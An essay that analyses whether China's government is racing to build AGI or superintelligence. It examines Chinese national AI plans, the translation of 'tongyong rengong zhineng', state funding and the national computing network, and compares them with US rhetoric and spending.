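# China's approach to frontier AI and its distance from the American frontier

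## What would it mean for China to race to superintelligence?

Nearly all the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are American or Chinese. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, American politicians and technology executives have often described the two countries as racing to build AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Specialists disagree about whether the Chinese government is in that race.

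The belief that China is racing to superintelligence is common and official in Washington. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a government-backed effort to develop AI at least as smart as people, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which is roughly human-level AI (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). A year later President Trump wrote in *Executive Order 14363* (2025) that America was in a race for global technology dominance in AI. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of a new federal AI task force and told the Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high" (Cybernews,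 *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). The belief is also a standing objection to slowing American AI development, as Qian describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

Many people who study Chinese policy think China is not racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", and they saw no sign of a Manhattan-type project. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is a general-purpose technology that lifts industry and services, not AGI. Both views are compatible with China taking AI seriously. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that the Chinese and American governments both think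 the country with the strongest AI will gain economic and military power, but that they are taking different approaches.

Specialists also disagree. In autumn 2025, the Jamestown Foundation argued in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that AGI had become a top priority of the Communist Party's technology planning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 and judged that China's claims to be working toward AGI were genuine.

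American technology companies have an interest in the answer. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accuse them of using the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case. The two sources are not independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The companies could benefit from the argument and still be right, so their motives don't settle much.

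### The terms

Some of the disagreement is over what terms mean. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a frontier model in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

AGI has no agreed definition, and the definitions in use differ enough to change the answer. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke take it to mean AI that can match, and perhaps outperform, humans on most cognitive tasks, which is close to how most people in this debate use the term. The congressional commission's 2024 report set a much higher bar. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the same commission, restates that definition as AI that would equal people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, has put the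 threshold at more than 80 percent of human capabilities. A system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a paralegal might well meet Wu's definition but would certainly not meet the commission's.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. It would have to outdo leading chemists, lawyers and military planners as well as leading mathematicians. US government documents now use the term more broadly, because in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change the legal meaning, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. Clayton's "Super Intelligence Force", for example, is a task force on AI in general.

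The phrase used in Chinese policy texts, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is also ambiguous. It can mean AGI or merely general-purpose AI, one system that handles many kinds of task. Luong points out that "general" comes before "artificial" in the Chinese, and takes the phrase to mean broadly capable AI, with no claim that it equals human intelligence. The Jamestown Foundation translates the same phrase as AGI, so people who read only the English can mistake one Chinese policy for two different ones.

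Diffusion is the spread of existing AI into firms, public services and daily life, as opposed to advancing the frontier. In early 2025, Chinese companies built the start-up DeepSeek's model into products from the messaging app WeChat to air conditioners, without needing a better model.

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models, and specialised chips supply most of it. One measure is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. By Luong's figures, the largest publicly known American run of 2025, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, or about 3% as many.

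Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Customers can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through its developer's service. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, and by March 2026 developers had posted more than 100,000 models derived from them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The main Chinese developers are the large technology companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and the younger firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and MiniMax. Huawei matters mostly as the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

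### Whose aims, and whose abilities

"Does China want superintelligence?" is hard to answer partly because "China" can mean the Party-state (the Communist Party and the government it controls) or Chinese companies, which may want different things. What either of them can do is a separate question.

*An anon asks the question*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2025, staged a debate over whether China is racing to AGI. The believer's best quotations came from founders. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had said "Our destination is AGI," and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had called AGI the only thing worth doing for the next ten years. These quotations are poor evidence of the Politburo's aims, though they are good evidence of the founders' own. They don't represent the whole industry either, since Baidu's Robin Li was saying at the time that the strongest models were far from AGI and that nobody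 knew how to get there. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy.

The Jamestown Foundation's argument is weak where it treats a remark by Wu of Alibaba as a sign that the Party-state now regards general intelligence as attainable and necessary. Wu said that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, but Wu runs a listed company that sells cloud computing. To connect Wu's ambitions to the leadership's, the foundation would need further evidence, such as officials repeating the goal or funding it. It also cites official texts, and its argument has to rest on those.

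China's ability to race is another separate question. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the same House hearing as Chan that China's grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030 outstrip its abilities. Qian complains that Americans regularly mistake goals in Chinese policy documents for things China has already done.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake and read weakness as lack of interest. A company that cannot buy 100,000 advanced chips will talk about efficiency whatever its founder would prefer. ChinaTalk's believer argued that Chinese firms would build giant clusters if they had the chips. The sceptic replied that China had added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024 but scattered them over many small sites, which suggests that it lacked conviction as well as hardware. Chan thinks both scarcity and government priorities pushed Chinese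 firms toward cheap, widely used models. Luong leaves open whether the approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. The difference matters because a preference is more likely to outlast the chip shortage.

### Four marks of a state race

Companies can race each other without their government racing anyone. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say this is the case in the United States, where firms are racing to AGI. A race by the state should have four signs: a stated goal of getting there first, money and chips concentrated on that goal, central direction of the labs, and secrecy.

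Evidence of a race to superintelligence would be a Chinese leader or plan stating the goal of building human-level or superhuman AI before the Americans do. A general ambition to lead in AI is too weak to count. China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the economic side of that aim as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. A country could reach both figures without ever training the best model. Washington's rhetoric is also weak evidence of a race. Trump's order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project, but the programme it launched, the Genesis Mission, pools federal data and computing for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

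Beijing can concentrate resources on a technology when it wants to, as it has in its drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, which Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like". The third round of the state chip fund came to $47 billion. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that export controls keep out of China. But chips also go into phones, cars and weapons, and the programme isn't evidence of what the AI is for. An equivalent effort for superintelligence would reserve a few enormous training clusters for chosen teams and fund them at the expense of everything else labelled AI.

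Central direction means that officials decide what the labs train, who works on it and who gets the chips. Regulation is different and can slow the labs down. Baidu had a first version of its ERNIE chatbot ready in March 2023, then waited months for the internet regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence before the public could use it. Subsidy isn't central direction either. RAND credits state support with making the industry more competitive but attributes most of its growth to private firms.

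Secrecy is the hardest sign of a race to judge. A government convinced that the first superintelligence would settle the balance of power would have a strong reason to stop its labs from publishing. Most Chinese labs release their weights, often with detailed technical reports, which is decent evidence that the state does not see those models as decisive. It is much weaker evidence against a hidden project. Such a project would still need many chips and researchers, so signs that these were being diverted would probably be a better guide than a lack of publications.

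These signs can be weak or strong, and one alone would not prove much. ChinaTalk said it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while their public tone shifted.

### How a phrase in Beijing becomes spending

Interpreting the evidence requires some knowledge of how China makes and carries out policy. The Politburo (the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Party) and the State Council (the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang) set the direction, and five-year plans state the priorities. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes the current plan (2026–2030) as an orienting document that signals targets and some of the tools for reaching them. Ministries then write the detailed policies, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, writes the rules for public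 chatbots. Local governments and companies carry out most of these policies. Cities including Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up their own AI laboratories and pilot zones.

China's AI plans become more specific below the level of the State Council. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) is addressed to every provincial government and ministry and covers AI Plus, the policy for using AI across the economy. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, considers the headline targets aspirational and looks to sector and provincial plans for the detail. One such plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, has two appendices on how particular industries, including aerospace and pharmaceuticals, should use large models.

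In this system, a vague phrase can attract funding before anyone has settled what it means. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A couple of months later, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, described this as AI that can do multiple tasks and is still at an early stage. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included it in a funding round with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, whose projects included data centres with just 1,024 chips. Anhui province adopted a three-year action plan under the same name and co-hosted a national competition with more than 300 teams. Some winners who set up in the province could get subsidies worth millions of dollars, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

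Local officials depend on their superiors for promotion and want to be seen acting on the latest instruction. A loose slogan makes this easy because they can usually apply it to projects the province already had in mind. Companies use the slogan because it appears in the grants. Some work under the label is more than opportunism. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works on agents with core human cognitive abilities, dates from 2020, well before the Politburo used the phrase.

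The Jamestown Foundation sees a national AGI goal taking shape in these local programmes. ChinaTalk's sceptic read the details of the same kind of programme and found health care, government services, urban management and self-driving cars, and these details are the better guide to what the money buys. Provincial enthusiasm can even conflict with what the central government wants. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that local governments rushed to build data centres with no realistic idea of demand or of the electricity available, and that the central government responded in the new five-year plan by taking control of where they are built.

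## What do China's national plans ask for, and do they aim at AGI?

China's main national AI texts are public and available in English. The five most important are the State Council's AI plan of 2017, state media accounts of Politburo meetings in April 2023 and April 2025, the AI Plus policy of August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI, appears briefly in the 2017 plan, the 2023 account and the Five-Year Plan, but not in the April 2025 account or the AI Plus policy.

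### The 2017 plan

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for China to keep up with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and to lead in some technologies and applications by 2025. By 2030 China was to reach world-leading levels in AI generally and become the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, which was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030. Related industries were to exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

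In the plan, the State Council openly sought a first-mover advantage and admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It had mostly practical uses in mind, in manufacturing, medicine, farming, city management, the courts and national defence. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that Beijing's priorities at the time were narrow systems for tasks such as recognising faces and driving cars.

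Those who find AGI in the plan rely on one entry in a box of eight topics for basic research. Translators including Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre and Graham Webster of Yale rendered it as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The Jamestown Foundation translates the same words as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", and concludes that generalisable intelligence was already a core research target. The entry is thin evidence because it has no date or budget and is listed alongside topics such as swarm intelligence and quantum computing. The foundation also contradicts itself, writing later in the same article that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term.

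In a bolder but less familiar line of the plan, the State Council asked for research on combinations of people and machines whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". So the planners had thought about matching human ability well before ChatGPT, though as one research topic among many and in systems that still included a human.

### The Politburo in 2023 and 2025

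In late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. The official account of the meeting has a single sentence on AI, after a passage on electric cars, charging points and the power grid. The leaders ask officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general AI), create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide reports that no earlier account of a Politburo meeting had promoted general AI, and that the 2017 plan and later documents had rarely mentioned it.

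State media translated the term into English in different ways. China Daily's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) uses "artificial general intelligence", while the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) uses "general artificial intelligence".

Chinese explanations of the phrase don't settle its meaning either. The *People's Daily* commentary of 2023 supports the modest meaning. But the *Economic Daily*, another official paper, defined the term as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", in Heide's translation, which is more than versatility. High Capacity, a newsletter by Chan of Brookings, quotes a Chinese text that equates the phrase with "strong AI" that can generalise as a person does and solve unfamiliar problems creatively. Still, it concludes that local governments seem to mean general-purpose AI when they use the phrase.

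Officials' next steps are more informative. Within weeks the city of Beijing, home to many of the leading AI companies, published measures to promote general AI. According to Heide, the city planned to pool and subsidise computing power with Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to assemble training data with nine founding partners. In one of the documents, the city called the need for compute urgent. A city would take these steps if it wanted its companies to build something like ChatGPT. The measures also had a more speculative part, which the Jamestown Foundation translates as "exploring new paths toward AGI", through robots and systems modelled on the brain.

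Two years later the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018. At these sessions an expert lectures the leaders and Xi Jinping gives a speech. The headline of Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), includes self-reliance and an orientation toward applications. Xi wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI", and asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software. He also invoked the whole-nation system, which concentrates state, industrial and scientific resources on one national goal. Here the goal was the healthy and orderly development of AI, with companies leading the work. The account has no dates or numbers and does not mention general AI.

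The Jamestown Foundation nonetheless calls the speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, because Xi gave frontier research as much weight as deployment and spoke a few months after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the frontier look reachable. It argues that Xi's speech at the 2018 session also presupposed an ambition to build AGI, without using the term. But the Politburo had already used the term before the 2025 session. If the leadership had wanted to make general AI a national goal after DeepSeek, a session devoted entirely to AI was the obvious occasion. This part of the foundation's case deserves little weight because it counts both the term and its absence as signs of an AGI programme, which makes it hard to test.

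### How AI Plus works

In August 2025 China's State Council issued AI Plus, the fullest account of how Beijing wants the country to use AI. The name means AI plus some sector, such as manufacturing or health care, and follows the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015. The policy covers six fields:

- **Science and technology:** scientific models, shared datasets, and AI in research on subjects such as biomanufacturing and 6G.
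- **Industry:** AI in the design, testing and running of factories, and in farming and services.
- **Consumption:** AI phones, cars, robots and home devices, and apps for productivity or companionship.
- **People's livelihoods:** virtual teachers, help with diagnosis, and care for children and the elderly.
- **Governance:** public services, disaster response, policing and control of cyberspace.
- **Global cooperation:** open-source technology, international rules and help for developing countries.

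Eight supporting tasks follow, on models, data, compute, places to test applications, open source, training people, regulation and finance, and security. The State Council wanted research on new model architectures, more efficient training, several technical approaches at once, and breakthroughs in the technology of very large computing clusters, but the text never mentions AGI. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment finds that the plan pays relatively little attention to the frontier and concentrates on what AI at roughly today's level can do for the economy and the Party.

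In AI Plus, the State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) applies the figures to the same two categories. Smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, and agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The figures don't measure the share of the economy that will run on AI or the share of firms that will have adopted it.

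The State Council did not specify what the percentages measure, which could be households, companies, workers or devices in use. Depending on which of these is counted, reaching 70% by 2027 could require transforming Chinese business or mostly require people to replace their phones. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, whether the figures apply to the six fields or to the whole economy, and got different answers. Sheehan thinks the targets are close to impossible to meet and too vague to measure, and that their real function is to signal a priority. For 2035 there is only a broad aim, that China will have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

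The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI Plus, and all regions and departments must carry it out in ways that suit their own conditions. The text includes no budget. Sheehan calls the way officials, companies and universities take up such policies "call and response". After the 2017 plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Ministries issued the more specific instructions that followed AI Plus. The energy plan appeared within weeks, and the manufacturing plan calls for the deep application of three to five general-purpose large models in that sector, in CSET's translation.

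The text of AI Plus gives little support for linking its targets to AGI, as the Jamestown Foundation does. Neither an AI phone nor an agent that books a delivery requires human-level AI, and a government could reach both targets with 2025 models.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The Five-Year Plan gives AI far more prominence than the previous one did. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum on the plan, counts 52 mentions, against six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counts 30, so the total depends on what one includes. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also in the DigiChina forum, considers AI the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. Before the plan was adopted, Arcesati had similarly expected, in *China's next five-year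 bet*, that AI would link policies on industry, science, energy, data and education.

Most of the AI policy in the 15th Five-Year Plan is in a part on "Digital China", according to EUCLERA's full English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. One chapter covers the supply of computing power, algorithms and data, the next covers AI across the economy and society, and a third covers regulation. A box on AI Plus repeats the six fields of the 2025 policy, and AI Safety in China notes that many formulations are almost word for word the same. It also notes that the 14th Five-Year Plan, which covered 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science. The new plan gives AI more importance but shifts the main emphasis to productive use.

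None of the plan's 20 headline indicators is about AI. The closest is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030. Research and development spending should grow by more than 7% a year. Both are "anticipatory" targets, which the government expects to reach, while forest cover, grain capacity and clean air have "binding" ones. At the parliamentary session that adopted the plan, the head of the NDRC cited a projection that AI-related industry would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, which matches the 2017 target for related industries.

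Some observers found this modest for a country with such strong AI companies. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, called the tone on AI "remarkably subdued" at a time when Chinese developers had seven of the 28 strongest language models on one index.

### Half a sentence on general AI

The planners mention general AI in a paragraph on algorithms. After encouraging innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, robots and swarm intelligence, they add 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore general AI development paths". *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. That is true only if the research topic in the 2017 plan does not count.

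Other translations differ slightly. AI Safety in China translates the phrase as pathways "towards AGI development". Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI" and, like Luong, takes the Chinese term to refer to breadth of use, not human-level intelligence. EUCLERA writes that China is "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but nothing in the Chinese corresponds to "actively" or "towards". "Towards" implies that China has not reached general AI, while paths "for" its development could also mean ways of improving something that already exists.

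There is a good case for the modest translation, because Chinese officials regularly contrast *tongyong* with models built for a single industry. In June 2025, for instance, the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", where the general ones were models that work in many industries. There is also a good case for "AGI", because some Chinese explanations of the phrase compare it with human reasoning, and Chinese founders who say they want to build AGI use the same term.

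The surrounding text in the Five-Year Plan suggests a meaning closer to AGI. In the next sentence, the planners call for developing both general-purpose and industry-specific large language models. They treat those models as existing technology to improve and use, but want researchers to explore paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. So they probably had in mind something beyond the models of early 2026, though not necessarily a system that equals people at everything, and certainly not superintelligence.

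An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that the plan's reference to AGI takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suggests that the planners did not really understand what AGI would mean. They may also have understood it and had other priorities. Length alone is a poor guide to importance, because a five-year plan covers everything from grain to space exploration and gives most subjects only a clause or two. The Politburo's single sentence in 2023 was enough to attract funding.

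The choice of verb is a better guide to how committed the planners are. For computer chips, machine tools and basic software, they promise "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs". They intend to develop fault-tolerant quantum computers, and in nuclear fusion they list specific experiments, including one with burning deuterium-tritium plasma. For general AI they promise to "explore", a verb that EUCLERA's English translation also uses for prize-based research funding and spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren.

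The planners may have chosen "explore" because nobody in early 2026 knew a reliable way to build AGI, although they set concrete tasks for fusion power and large quantum computers, which were also unsolved problems. Trivium China suggests that the government may not be convinced that scaling up current models is the only route, or may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept. The first of these explanations fits the city of Beijing's 2023 measures, which used almost the same words about new paths and connected them with robotics and brain-inspired systems. "Explore" may therefore reflect a search for alternatives to the American approach as well as a lack of urgency.

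One line on general intelligence uses a firmer verb. In a box on brain science, between treatments for brain diseases and programmes for other illnesses, the planners undertake to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". They give no date, budget or standard of success. This is reasonable evidence that the state wants research on general intelligence, but a project within a brain-science programme falls far short of a national race to build it.

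Costigan notes that the 2026 Government Work Report, from the same session, did not mention AGI. The report, in which the premier sets priorities for the coming year, covered AI Plus and open-source models and called for faster adoption of agents. Costigan concludes that the government considers general AI worth researching over several years but not urgent enough for its annual agenda.

### Two readings of the same documents

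The Jamestown Foundation's October 2025 article makes the main case that these documents aim at AGI, and its case is stronger than some of its quotations. The foundation argues that frontier research and diffusion are two parts of one strategy, in which diffusion brings revenue, economic growth and political legitimacy, and research breakthroughs give China powerful models that no foreign government can withhold. If this is right, AI Plus's long list of factories and hospitals doesn't show whether the leadership also wants AGI, because it would want AI used in those places either way.

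The foundation also describes how the idea moved between local and national institutions. Beijing and two national ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the city's measures followed in 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme on general AI that included robots, scientific AI, group intelligence and brain-inspired systems. Five months after the article appeared, the Five-Year Plan included general AI, listed directly after robots and swarm intelligence. This supports the foundation's argument that AGI was becoming an explicit goal of national policy.

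It uses the term AGI too broadly. It treats the industry ministry's instruction on general large models as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, and it calls the use of agents and foundation models "applied AGI". By that standard, both China and the United States already had AGI in 2025. The foundation shows convincingly that Beijing wants capable general models of its own, but not that Beijing has made human-level AI a separate goal for which it would give up other things.

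Trivium, Concordia AI, Chan, Costigan and Sheehan all think the government puts applications first, and not all of them rely on the modest translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Trivium calls the line in the Five-Year Plan an explicit reference to AGI, and Concordia AI's newsletter uses the term while warning that it may carry different connotations in Chinese. Both still conclude from what the rest of the plan emphasizes that nearer-term uses are the priority. The translation dispute therefore matters less than it first appears. Even if the phrase always means AGI, it is rare, has no deadline, and is absent from the policy that sets out what every province and ministry should do about AI.

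This "applications first" reading can also be taken too far, since the texts do not support "applications only". Xi asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, AI Plus has a section on making models more capable, and the Five-Year Plan contains studies of very large computing clusters. A government would not need all of this just to supply its factories with cheap chatbots.

The believer and the sceptic in ChinaTalk's dialogue accept many of the same facts. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called the technology a commanding height in great-power competition. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, on the other hand, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international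 competition". This evidence is consistent with both readings, because governments celebrate successful companies whatever their own plans for AI, Gao was not setting policy, and the believer could dismiss Ding's remark as diplomacy.

The useful evidence is what policymakers chose to ask for afterwards. The sceptic's best example is the 2025 Government Work Report, which Li and Liang reportedly discussed at their meeting. Although Li had heard from Liang, the best-known AGI enthusiast in China, he still asked for applications in the report, which promoted AI Plus, the wide use of large models, and AI phones and computers.

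AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan came after the dialogue, so they are a fair test of its two positions. If DeepSeek had convinced the leadership to pursue AGI, as the believer thought possible, these documents should have contained a goal, a deadline or at least a prominent commitment. AI Plus did not mention AGI, the Five-Year Plan mentioned it in one clause without a date, and the 2026 work report did not mention it. This evidence favours the sceptic. But a complete sceptic would probably not have expected the term to appear in the Five-Year Plan at all, so the believer was right that interest was growing.

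Public documents can also be deliberately misleading. Sheehan mentions that analysts such as Julian Gewirtz have asked whether the focus on applications is a smoke screen for a real focus on AGI, and accepts that a considerable hidden programme is possible. But Sheehan doubts that AGI is the true priority, because AI Plus will be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise money, chips, talent and officials' energy, all of which are scarce. Using AI Plus as a smoke screen would send every ministry and province after the wrong goal for years and use up resources that a secret AGI project would need.

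## Does the Chinese state run a coordinated frontier project?

The Chinese state does not appear to run a coordinated project to reach the frontier, though it spends heavily on AI and has tightened its control over the companies that build the best models. Its money goes to many competing companies and provinces, and the strongest models come from private firms. The Jamestown Foundation argues instead that state institutions, elite laboratories and companies work together on a single state-directed project, under a "new national system".

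### From atomic bombs to chips

The "new national system" is the foundation's translation of the new-style whole-nation system, which adapts an older model to an economy with private companies. Under the old model, China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched its first satellite in 1970, when it was still a very poor country. The state owned the factories and institutes, assigned scientists to the work and was the only customer, so it could keep these programmes secret and give them first claim on scarce people and materials.

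The chip programme, which Chan describes as a whole-of-nation effort, is the closest modern equivalent. The government supports firms such as AMEC, Naura and SMEE in developing the etching, deposition and lithography machines that chip factories need. Foreign companies already make these machines, so officials know what is missing and can tell when a Chinese firm has succeeded. This makes the goal suitable for central planning, whereas nobody could list what AGI requires in the same way.

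According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state's role in AI is to build computing centres, pay for competitions and research, and set standards for evaluation, safety and ethics. The state expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. This is a serious industrial policy, but the foundation does not name a team responsible for reaching AGI or a shared training run. Alibaba and ByteDance sell rival models, and Qian notes that Chinese companies have little incentive even to exchange data with one another.

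The provinces also have different goals. Osaji finds that places with strong AI industries, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui, mainly want to lead in innovation, while provinces with weaker AI industries, such as Yunnan, use AI to strengthen their international ties.

### Where the money goes

The state's dedicated AI fund is small by the standards of frontier AI. RAND puts the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund at about $8.2 billion, and the fund can invest in every layer of the industry from chips to robots. A newer state venture capital fund has $138 billion, but it covers many technologies. Chan says one of its key targets is embodied AI, or robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

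State banks can provide more. In January 2025 Bank of China, one of the largest, promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financing over five years for companies throughout the AI supply chain. Most bank finance has to be repaid, though, so it suits data centres with paying customers better than speculative research on superintelligence.

The largest reported sum is for data centres, in which Beijing was preparing to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's *Китай представи стратегия за по-дълбока интеграция на изкуствения интелект и телекомуникационния сектор*. That averages $59 billion a year. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about eleven times as much. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese spenders, planned just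 over $53 billion across three years.

Cities also issue compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power. The vouchers help start-ups test products or adapt existing models, but they do little for a company that wants to train a frontier model, because its main difficulty is finding enough advanced chips in one place.

Public finances limit some of this spending. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that general government revenue fell in 2025, for the first time in over 30 years outside the pandemic, and that the combined deficit of central and local government reached a record 9% of GDP. Many local governments have large debts and few ways to raise more revenue. But tight budgets don't explain the lack of a central project, because a leadership that thought the first AGI would decide the balance of power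 could probably find the money, as it has for chips.

### A national market for compute

The national integrated computing network looks more like a pooled effort. In April 2026 the leadership made it one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. China had 2,185 EFLOPS (quintillion, or 10¹⁸, arithmetic operations per second) of AI computing capacity in June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

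The network connects data centres with fast links so that customers in eastern cities can rent capacity in the north and west, where power is cheap. Computing centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing or Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Inner Mongolia has about a seventh of the national total.

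The network's central platform works as a marketplace. Xinhua reports that it has more than 10,000 business users, 200 service providers and 2,000 computing products. Officials running a crash programme would instead reserve the best chips for one or two teams.

The platform also covers only a small part of the country's computing capacity. At the end of 2025 it monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That was equal to about 7% of China's AI compute then. The article describes this capacity as serving the economy, major scientific research and government services.

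Spare capacity at many separate sites is also hard to use for frontier training. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so developers usually put them in one data centre or a few closely linked ones. Scattered chips are better suited to running finished models, which is what most businesses need.

Beijing does want some larger clusters. In November 2026, three agencies issued a roadmap that calls for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, according to *China’s 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). A company could train a strong model on one of these, but Chan notes that American data centres are deploying hundreds of thousands of chips.

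The national target is also modest. The industry ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity by 2030, according to City News Service's *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*. If capacity kept growing at the rate of the year to June 2026, China would reach that target around the end of 2027. The ministry may expect chip shortages to slow growth, but a government trying to move fast would probably have set a higher target.

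Osaji explains that the network is meant partly to reduce the waste from local governments' overbuilding, by letting companies rent underused data centres. RAND also criticises the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies, and reports that ByteDance and Baidu were complaining at the same time that they had too little compute. Chips can sit idle during a shortage if they are in the wrong places or in clusters too small for the leading labs. This mismatch is good evidence against central direction, since a national project short of compute would have had strong reason to stop local governments from scattering it.

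### The state's own laboratories

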